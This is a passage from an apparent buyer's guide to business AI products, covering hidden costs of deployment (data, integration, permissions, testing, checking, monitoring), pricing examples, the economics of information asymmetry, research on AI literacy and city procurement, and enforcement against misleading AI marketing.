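*The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, the 2024 RAND report behind headlines that "over 80%" of AI projects fail, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. ITPro lists five causes: managers and technical staff misunderstand each other about the problem, the data is inadequate, teams chase the newest technology, the organisation lacks the systems and staff to run a model, and the task is beyond what AI can do.

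In one misunderstanding RAND describes, managers ask for software that sets the price of a product, and the technical team builds a model that finds the price at which the most units sell. Suppose the product costs $6 to make. At $8 the firm sells 1,000 units and makes a profit of $2,000, while at $10 it sells 700 and makes $2,800. The model would recommend $8, as its builders intended, and the firm would make $800 less than it would at $10. Other interviewees had worked on data with patterns so obvious that a few "if-then" rules would have been enough.

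RAND advises leaders to commit a team to one problem for at least a year, which is sensible for a company building its own model but excessive for one buying a tool that takes meeting notes. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the people RAND interviewed were engineers without management duties, which may explain why leaders get so much of the blame. In a study that relied less on memory, three researchers worked alongside software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*. They too traced disappointing results to early dealings between developers and other staff, though they studied only one company.

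### Getting and cleaning data

The best evidence on data preparation comes from people who use automated machine learning (AutoML), the technology behind the no-code tools described earlier. For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers. Eight were using AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and 11 knew about it but had no plans to use it. An analyst in education said that building a model "is fast and easy", but that 40–50% of the team's time went on bringing data together.

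*Whither AutoML?* (2021) reports similar figures from interviews, held between October 2019 and March 2020, with 16 people who had used such tools at work. They spent about half their time preparing data and did roughly 80% of the preparation tasks by hand. They also rated the tools an average of 4.4 out of 5 for ease of use, the highest of the eight qualities they scored. Vendors' claims that these tools are easy to use are therefore correct for the part of the job that the tools do.

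A shop might want to predict which customers will cancel. If its billing system lists customers by account number and its support system lists them by email address, someone has to match the two. Someone must also decide whether a customer who pauses a subscription has cancelled. The spreadsheet may include a final refund date, which staff fill in only after a customer leaves. If that column stays in, the model will look almost perfect in testing but be useless in practice, because the date is blank for every current customer.

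Cleaning data can't recover information that nobody recorded. RAND's interviewees described online shops that had logged which links visitors clicked but not which other products were on the screen, so a model couldn't learn what visitors had passed over. In other cases the data exists but is too hard to reach. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Data Problem Stalling AI* describes a large hospital that scrapped a project after finding the necessary data scattered across 20 old systems.

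AutoML users also limited what they let the software do. For *AutoML in The Wild* (2023), Sun, Song and colleagues interviewed 19 users in mid-2022 and found three main complaints: users couldn't adapt the tools enough, couldn't see how the tools reached a result, and worried about privacy. Some checked results by hand, and many decided case by case whether to use the tools at all. In the survey for *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023), 73% of respondents had high or very high confidence in the results, but no respondent ran the software without human involvement.

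Almost everyone in these studies had technical training, and only two of the 16 people in *Whither AutoML?* had no machine learning training. Non-experts might spend less time on data because they don't notice its problems.

### Connecting existing systems

A chatbot that answers "Where is my order?" has to look up the order. If it also issues refunds, it needs permission to change records as well as read them. Modern software usually has an API for this, but with a 15-year-old stock system, someone may have to write a special program or export a file every night.

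Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had built AI agents and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in pilots or regular use for *Measuring Agents in Production*. For five of the 20 teams, difficulty fitting an agent into older systems and their security rules had limited what it could do or where it could work. The study covered only agents that reached real users, so it can't show how many others never did.

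*A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* (Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single project. Staff at the Mass General Brigham hospital group built an agent that reads doctors' notes to find harmful side effects of immunotherapy, a type of cancer treatment. The paper draws on that work and on interviews with 21 people involved. Less than 20% of the effort went into the model and its instructions, and the rest went into other work, including data, testing, approvals and fitting the agent into people's jobs.

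The team saved itself a lot of work by asking how fresh the data had to be. It had planned to analyse notes as doctors wrote them, which would have required a custom connection to the live records. But staff had 96 hours to register an affected patient, so the team used an existing research database that the hospital updated every 24 to 36 hours. Many businesses could also avoid a live connection, for example when they use till data for a weekly sales forecast.

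A hospital has more to lose from a mistake than most companies, so its 80% figure may not apply elsewhere. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that retailers, for example, might manage with a "lighter touch".

### Setting access rights

Some assistants answer questions by searching a company's documents. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a guide to where company AI projects stall, recommends giving an assistant no more access than the person using it has. One team in Pan and colleagues' study set up its agent this way. The rule is sound, but it works only if the existing permissions are correct.

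Suppose a payroll manager saves a salary spreadsheet in 2022. To share it with one colleague, the manager changes the folder's settings so that everyone in the company can open it, then forgets to change them back. For four years nobody else looks at the file, because nobody else knows it is there.

The company then buys an assistant, which indexes all the company's files. A salesperson asks it, "Am I paid less than the rest of my team?" The assistant searches the index for anything about pay and finds the spreadsheet. It confirms that the settings let the salesperson open the file, then answers with the colleagues' names and salaries. The vendor's claim that the product "respects existing permissions" is true, but the file had been safe only because it was hard to find.

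To prevent this, the buyer has to list the files and folders that everyone can open and ask their owners who needs access. It can keep payroll, personnel and legal folders out of the index until the owners have answered. Before launch, someone should log in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, dismissals and passwords. The vendor may supply a tool that lists the open folders, but the tool can't identify which are open by mistake.

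A company also has to end employees' access when they leave. With single sign-on, staff use one company account for every program, so closing that account ends all their access. *The Deployment Wall* cites research in which most companies' connections to generative AI lacked single sign-on. Someone at those companies must remember to close each departing employee's AI account separately.

### Security and privacy review

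In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. In response, some teams used contracts to bar the model's supplier from training on their data, and some let the agent read records but not change them. A buyer's review should also find out where the vendor stores the data, how long it keeps it, and which other companies receive it. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company probably receives the data.

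Confidentiality requirements can change which product a buyer ends up using. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 people at 12 companies about AI in software development. Some of the companies could not send confidential material to an outside service, so they ran smaller, less capable models on their own machines. A manager at one of these companies who had watched a demonstration of a larger model would not have seen the product the company ended up using.

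### Testing on the buyer's own cases

Preparing the test at Mass General Brigham took about six months. Two people separately labelled each patient's notes, and a cancer specialist settled disagreements. The agent detected 84% of the side effects, and 95% of its reports were correct. After the agent passed, the team ran it for three months, recording its alerts without showing them to doctors outside the project.

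Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test cases, and relied on users' comments, monitoring, and trials of one version against another. But even a small buyer can run a useful test. An accounts clerk could take 100 old invoices, write down the correct entries and compare them with the software's. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. If the software gets 90 right, its true accuracy on such invoices is probably between 83% and 95%. That range is too wide to choose between two good products, but the result is enough to reject a claim of 99%.

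### Training staff and checking outputs

Hospital staff in the chest-scan programme had little time for training, and some were unsure how they were supposed to use the software. Training also has to cover more than how to operate the software. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business professionals assessed data analyses that AI had produced. They were sceptical but still struggled to find the flaws, even ones that required no technical knowledge. Explanations that set out the AI's choices and the alternatives helped them notice problems, though some participants lacked the interest or ability to go into detail.

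This makes having a person check everything a weaker safeguard than it sounds, yet most organisations depend on it. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents relied on people to judge their agents' output, and 68% of the agents took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Two participants in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study said that for some complex tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check the AI's. One company with strict safety rules required two people to review each piece of code. But at another company, AI code review reportedly cut bug-fixing time from days or weeks to hours.

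Before buying, a firm can estimate how long checking will take. If software drafts 100 letters a day and each takes three minutes to check, someone will spend five hours a day checking. Reading one letter in five takes an hour, but then any mistakes in the other 80 reach customers. Some of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed compromised by having a second model rate how reliable each answer looked. People checked all the low-rated answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample showed how often the second model missed a mistake.

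### Monitoring

Machine learning systems were hard to maintain long before chatbots. In 2015 Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that the learning code is a small part of a working system, and that far more of the software collects data, checks it and monitors the results. They summed up the difficulty as "changing anything changes everything". For example, if a shop starts recording prices with tax included, a model trained on the old prices may make worse predictions without triggering an error message.

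Renting a language model removes some of that upkeep but adds another kind, because the supplier can change the model. Gallifant and colleagues found that monthly updates required ongoing testing, and they rebuilt parts of their system every few months because of new vendor tools. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied kept an old model running beside the new one because the new one broke their agents. Even a better model can cause this problem. For example, a program that accepts only "YES" may stop working when the new model returns "Yes, because the invoice is overdue". A buyer who kept the 100 test invoices can run them again after each update.

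### Leaving the vendor

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because switching costs too much, even when a better or cheaper product is available. In AI, some lock-in has ordinary causes, such as data in a format that other programs can't read. An interviewee in *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* complained that commercial services "force you to embrace their solution" from start to finish.

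Some lock-in is specific to AI. Staff spend months adjusting their instructions to suit one model, and another model may respond to those instructions differently. Some companies must also be able to reproduce old results, which requires the exact model version that produced them. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that, for this reason, one company treated continued access to old versions as something to settle in the contract.

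The best time to negotiate is before signing. The buyer can ask for the right to export its documents, instructions, corrections and usage records in a common format, and for notice before the vendor withdraws a model. The buyer should keep its test cases outside the product so it can try them on a rival product.

### What the vendor does take away

Vendors can reasonably claim that hosted products, which run on the vendor's computers, save customers a great deal of work, because the customer doesn't have to buy servers, train a model or install security updates. *Threefold model for AI Readiness* (Alnajjar, Alnajjar and Hämäläinen, 2025) reports interviews with six Finnish health-technology companies, one of which estimated that a custom AI project typically costs €300,000 to €400,000. That is far too much for a small business, but it can subscribe to a hosted assistant for a fraction of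 that price.

Language models have also removed work that older products left to the customer. Ten years ago, a firm that wanted to sort customer emails might have needed thousands of labelled examples to train a model, but now it can describe the categories in a paragraph. Fourteen of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews used models exactly as the supplier provided them, and two said further training was unnecessary because the models already did what they needed. Mass General Brigham still spent months labelling notes, but it needed the labels to measure the agent and refine its instructions rather than to train a model.

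AI may take over more of the installation too. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026), published in November, tested 15 models on the job of an engineer whom a vendor sends to adapt its product to a customer. The task, based on a real company's project, was to build a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries. The researchers withheld some of the customer's requirements, and the strongest models worked out over 80% of them. Only 25% of the attempts to build the system met all three conditions for acceptance. The researchers recommend that a person review the requirements and the plan, so a buyer still needs someone who knows what the business wants.

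Some buyers need hardly any integration. If a ten-person firm keeps all its files in one online office suite and wants help drafting emails, the claim "ready in days" may be accurate. In Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study, the company that had gone furthest with agents had its systems on a single cloud platform and had few old systems to connect.

### Paying by use

A subscription costs the same whether or not staff use the product. Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays for each token the model reads or writes, or for each task. This suits a firm with few or irregular tasks, but an agent's bill is hard to predict because one task can involve many calls to the model.

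The cost of a task can rise much faster than the number of calls. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens of new material and, at every step, the model reads everything so far. It reads 2,000 tokens in the first call, 4,000 in the second and 6,000 in the third. Over n calls the total is:

2,000 × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A task with ten calls uses 110,000 tokens, and one with 30 calls uses 930,000. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the first costs $0.33 and the second $2.79, so three times as many calls cost about eight and a half times as much. These figures exclude the cost of the text the model writes and any discounts suppliers may give for rereading the same text.

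Suppose a firm gives the agent 5,000 tasks a month, and 10% of them need 30 calls each. The bill is about $2,880, almost half of it for the long tasks. If the share of long tasks rises to 20%, perhaps because customers start sending more complicated questions, the firm pays about $4,110, or 43% more for the same number of tasks. A pilot on simple cases would not have revealed this increase.

Running costs can be hard to predict and still be low. The Mass General Brigham agent calls its model several times for each note. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a cost of 2.1 cents a note with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, or about $18.50 for 884 notes. If a person took two minutes to read each note, at the $38 an hour from Forrester's Copilot study, the same work would cost about $1,120. Pan and colleagues' interviewees also called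 running costs negligible compared with the pay of the experts whose work the agents did, except in high-volume jobs, for which one team ran a model on its company's own machines.

A buyer can ask the vendor for a monthly spending limit, a warning at half that limit, and a cap on calls per task. A fixed price per completed task shifts the risk to the vendor, provided the contract defines "completed".

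### A first-year budget

The table below estimates what a document-searching assistant might cost a firm of 200 people in its first year. The licence price of $30 a month and the wage of $38 an hour come from Forrester's 2025 study of Copilot. The hours are assumptions, and so are the hourly rates of $60 for the firm's own technical and legal staff and $150 for an outside contractor. The 80 regular users are 40% of the staff, close to the 37% weekly use in Microsoft's randomised experiment.

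| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 200 people × $30 × 12 months | $72,000 |
| Data work, including open folders | 200 hours × $60 | $12,000 |
| Integration | 80 hours × $150 | $12,000 |
| Security, privacy and contract review | 100 hours × $60 | $6,000 |
| Testing before launch | 100 hours × $38 | $3,800 |
| Training | 200 people × 4 hours × $38 | $30,400 |
| Checking outputs | 80 users × 5 minutes × 220 days × $38 an hour | $55,700 |
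| Monitoring and support | 4 hours a week × 52 weeks × $60 | $12,500 |
| Total | | $204,400 |

Licences make up 35% of the total. Checking costs nearly as much, although it takes each regular user only five minutes a day and does not appear on an invoice. If staff already subtract checking time from the savings they report, the firm should remove the checking row to avoid counting it twice. That leaves $148,700. To cover this, each of the 80 regular users would have to gain about 13 minutes of useful work a day.

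If the firm bought licences and training for only the 80 people who will use the product, instead of for everyone, the total cost would fall to about $143,000. The useful work each of them would need to gain would fall from 13 minutes a day to about eight. A firm can't know in advance who those people are, so it has good reason to start with a small number of licences and add more when staff ask for them.

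A simpler product can cost far less to introduce. If the same firm bought a note-taking tool for 20 salespeople at the same price per licence, the licences would cost $7,200. An hour of training for each salesperson and ten hours of review would add about $1,360. Licences would then make up 84% of the total cost, so the vendor's price list would be a fairly good guide to the budget.

By the second year, most of the work of setting up the assistant is over. With 200 licences, the firm would pay about $140,000 that year for subscriptions, checking and monitoring, plus the cost of training new staff. A rival product would have to be cheap or good enough to justify repeating much of the integration, review, testing and training.

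## Studies of what buyers know and how they choose

A company that sells an AI product usually knows more about it than the customer does, or could find out more easily. Economists call this information asymmetry. Their theories predict that buyers will struggle with some AI products much more than with others, and studies of people partly support this prediction.

### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones ("lemon" is an American word for a bad car). The same reasoning applies to software that reads invoices. Suppose equal numbers of vendors sell good, middling and poor products, but they all advertise 99% accuracy and their demonstrations look alike.

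| Product | Yearly worth to the buyer | Yearly cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| Middling | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Poor | $2,000 | $1,000 |

A buyer who can't tell the products apart will pay no more than their average worth, which is $7,000. At that price the vendors of good products lose $2,000 on every sale, so they leave the market. The remaining products are worth $4,500 on average, and once buyers realise this and lower their offers, the vendors of middling products leave too. Only poor products remain, selling for $2,000 or less. If buyers could recognise quality, all three kinds would sell, because each is worth more than it costs to supply. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated customers lose.

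In Akerlof's own example, nobody trades at all. Cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price p of up to 2, only people whose cars have a quality below p will sell, so the average quality on sale is p ÷ 2. The average car is then worth this much to a buyer:

1.5 × (p ÷ 2) = 0.75p

Since 0.75p is less than p, nobody buys. A price above 2 doesn't help, because average quality can't rise above 1.

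The market for business AI has not collapsed, and British adoption has grown since 2023. Buyers can often try a product free or cancel after a month, which Akerlof's car buyers could not. Akerlof's model also assumes that sellers know how good their products are, but many AI vendors have never measured this. Serving one more customer costs a software vendor very little, so a low price may not force it out of business. The vendor is more likely to cut spending that customers can't see, such as testing.

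Akerlof describes several arrangements that reduce the problem, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand lets customers retaliate against a bad product by not buying the company's other products. This is a good reason for a small firm to prefer AI from a supplier it already uses. But a brand is a rough guide to the quality of any single product, as the uneven record of Epic's hospital models showed.

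### Products that stay hard to judge

Economists also sort products by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer may not know even afterwards whether it was the right one. A repaired car may run well, but its owner can't tell whether it needed the new part. Software is among the paper's main examples of credence goods, but AI products differ a great deal in when, or whether, buyers can judge them.

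| AI product | When the buyer can judge it |
|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Within days, because people who attended can spot mistakes |
| Invoice reading | Within weeks, if someone checks a sample |
| Sales forecasts | After months, when the real figures arrive |
| Fraud detection | Never fully, because nobody sees the fraud it missed |
| Screening of job applicants | Never fully, because nobody sees how rejected people would have done |
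| A consultant's advice to build a custom system | Perhaps never, because the buyer doesn't learn whether a cheaper one would have done |

Akerlof's model best fits the products near the top of the table, since their vendors may know about faults that customers discover only after paying. The products near the bottom are credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. One city in the interview study described below had bought an AI system for detecting gunshots, and the vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff had to invent their own measures.

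The consultant is the classic case, because the same expert identifies the problem and sells the solution. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains that such an expert can either supply what the customer needs or exploit the customer's ignorance. In economists' terms, an AI consultant could overtreat a firm by selling it an agent when it needs three "if-then" rules, undertreat it by selling it a cheap chatbot that can't do the job, or overcharge it by billing for hours that nobody worked.

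Dulleck and colleagues tested possible cures in an experiment in which 936 people played sellers and customers. Each customer needed either a low-quality or a high-quality product but didn't know which. The seller posted a price for each, learned what the customer needed once the customer had agreed to buy, and then chose what to supply and which price to charge. The experiment had 16 versions, which combined four possible changes to the market:

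- Liability meant that the seller had to supply a product good enough for the customer's needs.
- Verifiability meant that the seller had to charge the price of the product it had actually supplied.
- Reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- Competition meant that customers could choose among several sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market work well. In the experiment, liability made a large difference and verifiability made little or none. Reputation also had little effect. Competition lowered prices and produced the most trade, but without liability, sellers often supplied products that didn't meet the customer's needs.

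This suggests that an AI buyer gains much more from a promise that the product will do the job than from learning exactly which model it uses. The evidence is limited, because the players were in a laboratory and each knew only how a seller had treated them personally. Reputation might work better with online reviews. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments in which reputation did improve the market for experience goods, whose quality buyers can judge after using them. A vendor's other customers may therefore judge a note-taking tool well but a fraud detector poorly, because they can't see what it misses either.

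Some evidence outside the laboratory suggests that knowledge protects buyers. Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. Doctors may be healthier or more afraid of surgery, so this doesn't prove that surgeons exploit ignorance.

### Promises and the firms that rate them

Sociologists have studied how promises about a technology attract money and customers before anyone knows whether it works. Nerlich (2017), in a University of Nottingham blog post, explains their idea that expectations are "performative", meaning that they lead people to act now, for example by investing, in ways that help bring about the expected future.

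Gartner's forecast that a third of business software will include agents by 2028 could be self-fulfilling. Vendors may add agents to avoid looking outdated, and customers may budget for them because everyone expects agents to be normal. The forecast could then come true even if few of the agents were worth their price, so a correct forecast of adoption is poor evidence that buying was wise.

But promising a capability early can also attract the money needed to build it. Investors funded AI agents when the agents were unreliable, and agents have since improved a great deal. The improvement does little to help customers who bought the earlier version and needed it to work then.

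Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call firms that sell predictions about technology "promissory organizations". These include industry analysts such as Gartner, which rate vendors for buyers. Analysts also sell research and advice to those vendors, which gives them a reason to rate the vendors favorably.

A conflict of interest doesn't prove that the ratings are biased. Buyers also pay for the research, and would have little reason to keep paying if the ratings misled them. Gartner also risked displeasing thousands of vendors when it estimated that only about 130 companies sell real agents.

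Even honest ratings can give buyers a distorted picture. Vendors often pay for the right to circulate an analyst's report. If a report rates ten vendors and only the top three pay to circulate it, every buyer who gets a copy from a vendor will get it from a highly rated one. The next year, a different three may do well on different criteria. Buyers who see an award on a vendor's website should check the criteria, because a high score for "vision" or market share is no evidence that the product is accurate.

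### Does knowing less make people keener?

If AI vendors profit from ignorance, people who know little about AI should be easier to sell to. In most of the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In four polls, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted the opposite.

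One study compared 27 countries and found that people were less positive about AI in countries with more AI skills. The link shrank by about 40% after the researchers adjusted for national differences in health, education and income. In the other six studies, five of which are in the table, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about AI.

| Participants | What they were rating | Extra willingness with five fewer correct answers |
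|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | 0.25 points |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | 0.5 points |
| 1,006 Americans, chosen to represent the country | AI or a human for five tasks (1–7) | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 members of an online panel | AI products in general (1–7) | 0.2 points |
| 1,099 online workers | AI or a human for 26 tasks (1–7) | 0.25 points |

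These differences are modest. Among the 401 online workers, test scores accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how much people used AI. On the scales that compared AI with a human, 4 meant indifference, so someone whose rating rose from 2 to 2.5 would still prefer a human.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical. These people also thought AI less capable and feared it more, so they weren't simply more confident that it worked. The seventh study tested this explanation with 1,006 consumers. Some rated tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, and the rest rated tasks that don't, such as checking facts. People with five fewer correct answers were about 0.6 points more willing to use AI for the human-seeming tasks and about 0.4 points less willing to use it for the others.

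The researchers measured people's knowledge of AI but didn't change it, so their results don't show that teaching people about AI would make them less inclined to use it. People who know more about AI also differ in other ways. For instance, those who scored higher on the AI test tended to score higher on a general knowledge test, though the link between AI test scores and AI use remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

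*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data from the 401 online workers and found the same overall link, but it came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. Depending on the tool, 65% to 78% of participants had not used it in the previous six months. For these tools, the predicted share of non-users rose from 50% among people with very low AI knowledge to 82% among those with very high knowledge. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%.

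For writing assistants, the link was not statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes adjusted for age, income and other factors, but it was significant with the adjustments Tully and colleagues had used. It is therefore too early to conclude that knowledge makes no difference for writing assistants. Careless answers could explain part of the pattern for the less common tools, because someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and also seem to use tools that most people have never tried. An attention check at the start of the survey would have removed some of these people, but probably not all.

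The kind of AI knowledge buyers have may also affect how they choose. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people with a better understanding of AI ethics considered uses of AI less acceptable, while people with more practical AI skills were more confident in their judgements about personal uses. A manager who has taken a prompt-writing course may therefore be more confident about a purchase without being better at judging it.

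### From consumers to business buyers

Participants in Tully and colleagues' studies gave opinions or recalled their own habits, and none was spending an employer's money. A business buyer may have colleagues who object, a budget to defend and a previous product to compare with the new one. Many business tasks, such as reading invoices or forecasting stock, seem to need few human qualities. If the seventh study is a good guide, people who know more about AI should be keener on products for those tasks than people who know less. Buyers' lack of knowledge about AI is more likely to help sell a chatbot that seems to sympathise with customers.

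Tully and colleagues also asked 36 senior executives at a large European insurance company whom they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who knew more about AI. The researchers treat this as a mistake, but the executives could be right about some products, such as those that calculate premiums, because that task is closer to checking facts than to writing an opinion piece.

The executives' answers show what they believed about customers but don't measure how well they understood AI. DSIT's interviews, in which few British firms could explain AI agents, come closer to measuring understanding. A buyer can still choose a product sensibly without being able to explain how it works, just as a firm can choose a good van without an engineer. But the buyer needs to know what a good result looks like, and the best account of how people cope without that knowledge comes from American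 cities.

### How seven cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). Most of the employees worked in technology departments, so they probably knew more about software than the average business buyer. Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI.

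The cities were using purchasing rules written for all kinds of goods. For a large purchase in one city, ten employees scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as its team and its project plan, then invited the three with the highest scores to give a demonstration. Technology staff typically checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with existing systems, but they didn't usually ask how often it gave wrong answers. Leaving out that question makes sense for a payroll program, which either follows its rules or has a bug, but a language model can produce false information even when it is working normally.

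One purchasing specialist told Johnson and colleagues, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Salespeople filled some of the gaps in buyers' knowledge, mainly through demonstrations, but vendors often left out basic information unless someone asked for it. One participant's team bought a chatbot without considering that it might make things up, and inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

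Buyers who ask better questions may still be unable to judge the answers. A privacy manager in a large city described asking vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match the real results, but not knowing whether the answer was good. What counts as a good score depends on the purchase. A forecast that explains 60% of the variation in sales could be very useful to a shop that has been guessing, but useless to one whose simple spreadsheet already explains 70%. A buyer can make more sense of such a number by asking how the current method scores on the same data.

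Many purchases never went through these checks. Employees in some cities could buy cheap software with an official payment card or use free tools without telling anyone, and one city ran a generative AI trial for $5. Other cities adopted a contract that another government had already negotiated. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already had, and some employees couldn't switch these off. Cheap tools can still be risky, since even a free transcription tool can send confidential conversations to its maker.

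Staff who understood the problems couldn't always act on them. In one city, a technology director cancelled a purchase after the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". City policy gave her the power to do so. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. Some vendors behaved much better, including one that explained where its drones' software was inaccurate, and the city avoided using the drones in those places.

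Johnson and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, and large cities were over-represented. The interviews took place when several cities were just starting to write rules for AI. A small firm has fewer procedures in its way than a city does, but it also has less leverage to get answers from a reluctant vendor.

### Looking modern and saving face

A buyer may understand a product's weaknesses and want it anyway. Suppose a director thinks a $50,000 product has a 40% chance of saving the company $100,000 and a 60% chance of saving nothing. On average, the company would lose $10,000. But the director may get credit for "bringing in AI" as soon as the contract is signed, and if the product fails, may be able to point to competitors' failures. Refusing to buy would hurt the director's reputation more if a competitor then succeeded.

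Companies do seem to benefit from talking about AI. Li's study found small share-price rises, and start-up founders told Winecoff and Watkins that it gave them credibility. This is evidence that buyers have a temptation to choose AI products for these benefits, but neither study observed anyone choosing a product, so they don't show how often buyers give in to it.

The person who chose a product often helps judge whether it worked. Psychologists have found that people tend to put more money into a failing project if they chose it themselves than if they inherited it, which is called escalation of commitment. A manager may also keep quiet about a poor result to protect a promotion or a good relationship with the vendor. Success rates in surveys of managers could therefore be too high.

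Confidentiality may make people franker. Several of the city employees told Johnson and colleagues, under pseudonyms, that they regretted how they had negotiated a contract. Many cities required staff to get permission before taking part, and one participant's department was wary of researchers it didn't know. A buyer checking a vendor's references will probably learn more from a private phone call than from a quotation on the vendor's website.

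Knowing more about AI won't remove these motives. A company can reduce their influence by writing down, before a pilot starts, what result would end it, and by having someone who didn't propose the product judge the outcome.

### Which safeguards work

Lists of questions for vendors cost little, and Johnson and colleagues found that they helped cities work out what to ask. But vendors can decline to answer, and most of those who filled in the GovAI FactSheet declined to provide the performance results it requested. The city that cancelled its purchase had both a question and the authority to reject a bad answer. A small firm can copy this by choosing three questions and deciding beforehand which answers would end the discussion. A firm buying an invoice reader, for example, might require results from a test on at least 500 invoices, including the number of errors and the test date.

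A pilot on the buyer's own data gives better information because the vendor doesn't choose the cases. The buyer's own data matters because, with Epic's sepsis models, a hospital could not have learned from any national figure how accurate they would be on its own patients. But several cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had to sign a contract before they could use the product, when the test should come first.

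A pilot can also be too small to test a product that detects rare events. If one invoice in 200 is fraudulent, a trial on 400 invoices will include about two frauds. A product that catches half of all fraud would have a one in four chance of catching both. The firm could instead mix 50 old frauds into a batch of genuine invoices. A product that catches half would find about 25, and one that catches 90% would find about 45. Someone already spotted the old frauds, so the product may do worse on cleverer ones.

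Payment by result has the best support from theory. Akerlof points out that a guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller, and liability helped more than any other change in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment. A guarantee can also help buyers recognise a good product, because it costs the vendor much less to offer when the product rarely fails. If a vendor charges $10,000 and refunds customers whose product fails, refunds average $1,000 per sale at a 10% failure rate and $6,000 at 60%.

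The difficulty is defining the result. Suppose a shop pays $1 for each customer enquiry that a chatbot "resolves". Out of 1,000 enquiries, the chatbot solves 600 and passes 250 to staff, and in the other 150 the customers give up in frustration. If the vendor counts every chat that didn't reach staff as resolved, the shop pays $750 instead of $600, and the vendor can earn more by making staff harder to reach. A better contract would exclude customers who come back with the same problem within three days, which is the measure Alibaba used in its experiment. It would still count customers who give up and never return. A guarantee is also worth little if the vendor goes bankrupt or the contract caps the vendor's liability at a small sum.

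The laboratory result does not prove that such contracts work for AI. Sellers in the experiment could not break the liability rule, and they knew exactly what each customer needed. An AI vendor may not know whether its product will work with a customer's data, so it may refuse to take the risk or charge heavily for it.

Outside certification appeals to buyers who can't interpret test results. Several city employees wanted someone else to vet products. Akerlof cites the licensing of doctors as an example of how certification can help in other markets. But a certificate covers only what the certifier examined, and a third of the certified radiology products described earlier had no peer-reviewed evidence.

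Certifying accuracy would be harder. Johnson and colleagues note that public services lack standard test sets. A certifier would also have to repeat its tests when a vendor changed the model. If retesting were expensive, small vendors with good products might be unable to afford a certificate.

Buyers with similar needs could share the testing instead. The first-year budget given earlier allowed $3,800 for testing before launch. If 20 accountancy firms split that cost and pooled their old invoices, with confidential details removed, each would pay $190. They could run the same test on several products and keep some invoices secret so that vendors couldn't prepare for them. Each firm would still have to check a few of its own most unusual invoices.

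## Enforcement and court records

Government investigators have legal powers to demand documents, including a vendor's internal messages, and to question employees. Buyers can test a product but don't have access to this evidence. The resulting cases contain detailed accounts of how some companies came to sell AI that, according to the authorities, did not do what the advertising promised.

Enforcement cases can't show how common false claims about AI products are. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC brought 12 AI-washing cases between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Seven appear to concern coaching or "business opportunities", schemes that promise buyers an income, so at most five concerned anything else. Investigators also pick their cases, and they rarely publish anything when a vendor's claims turn out to be true. Staffing limits the number of cases too, so an agency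 that can handle six a year will bring about six whether 50 vendors are lying or 500.

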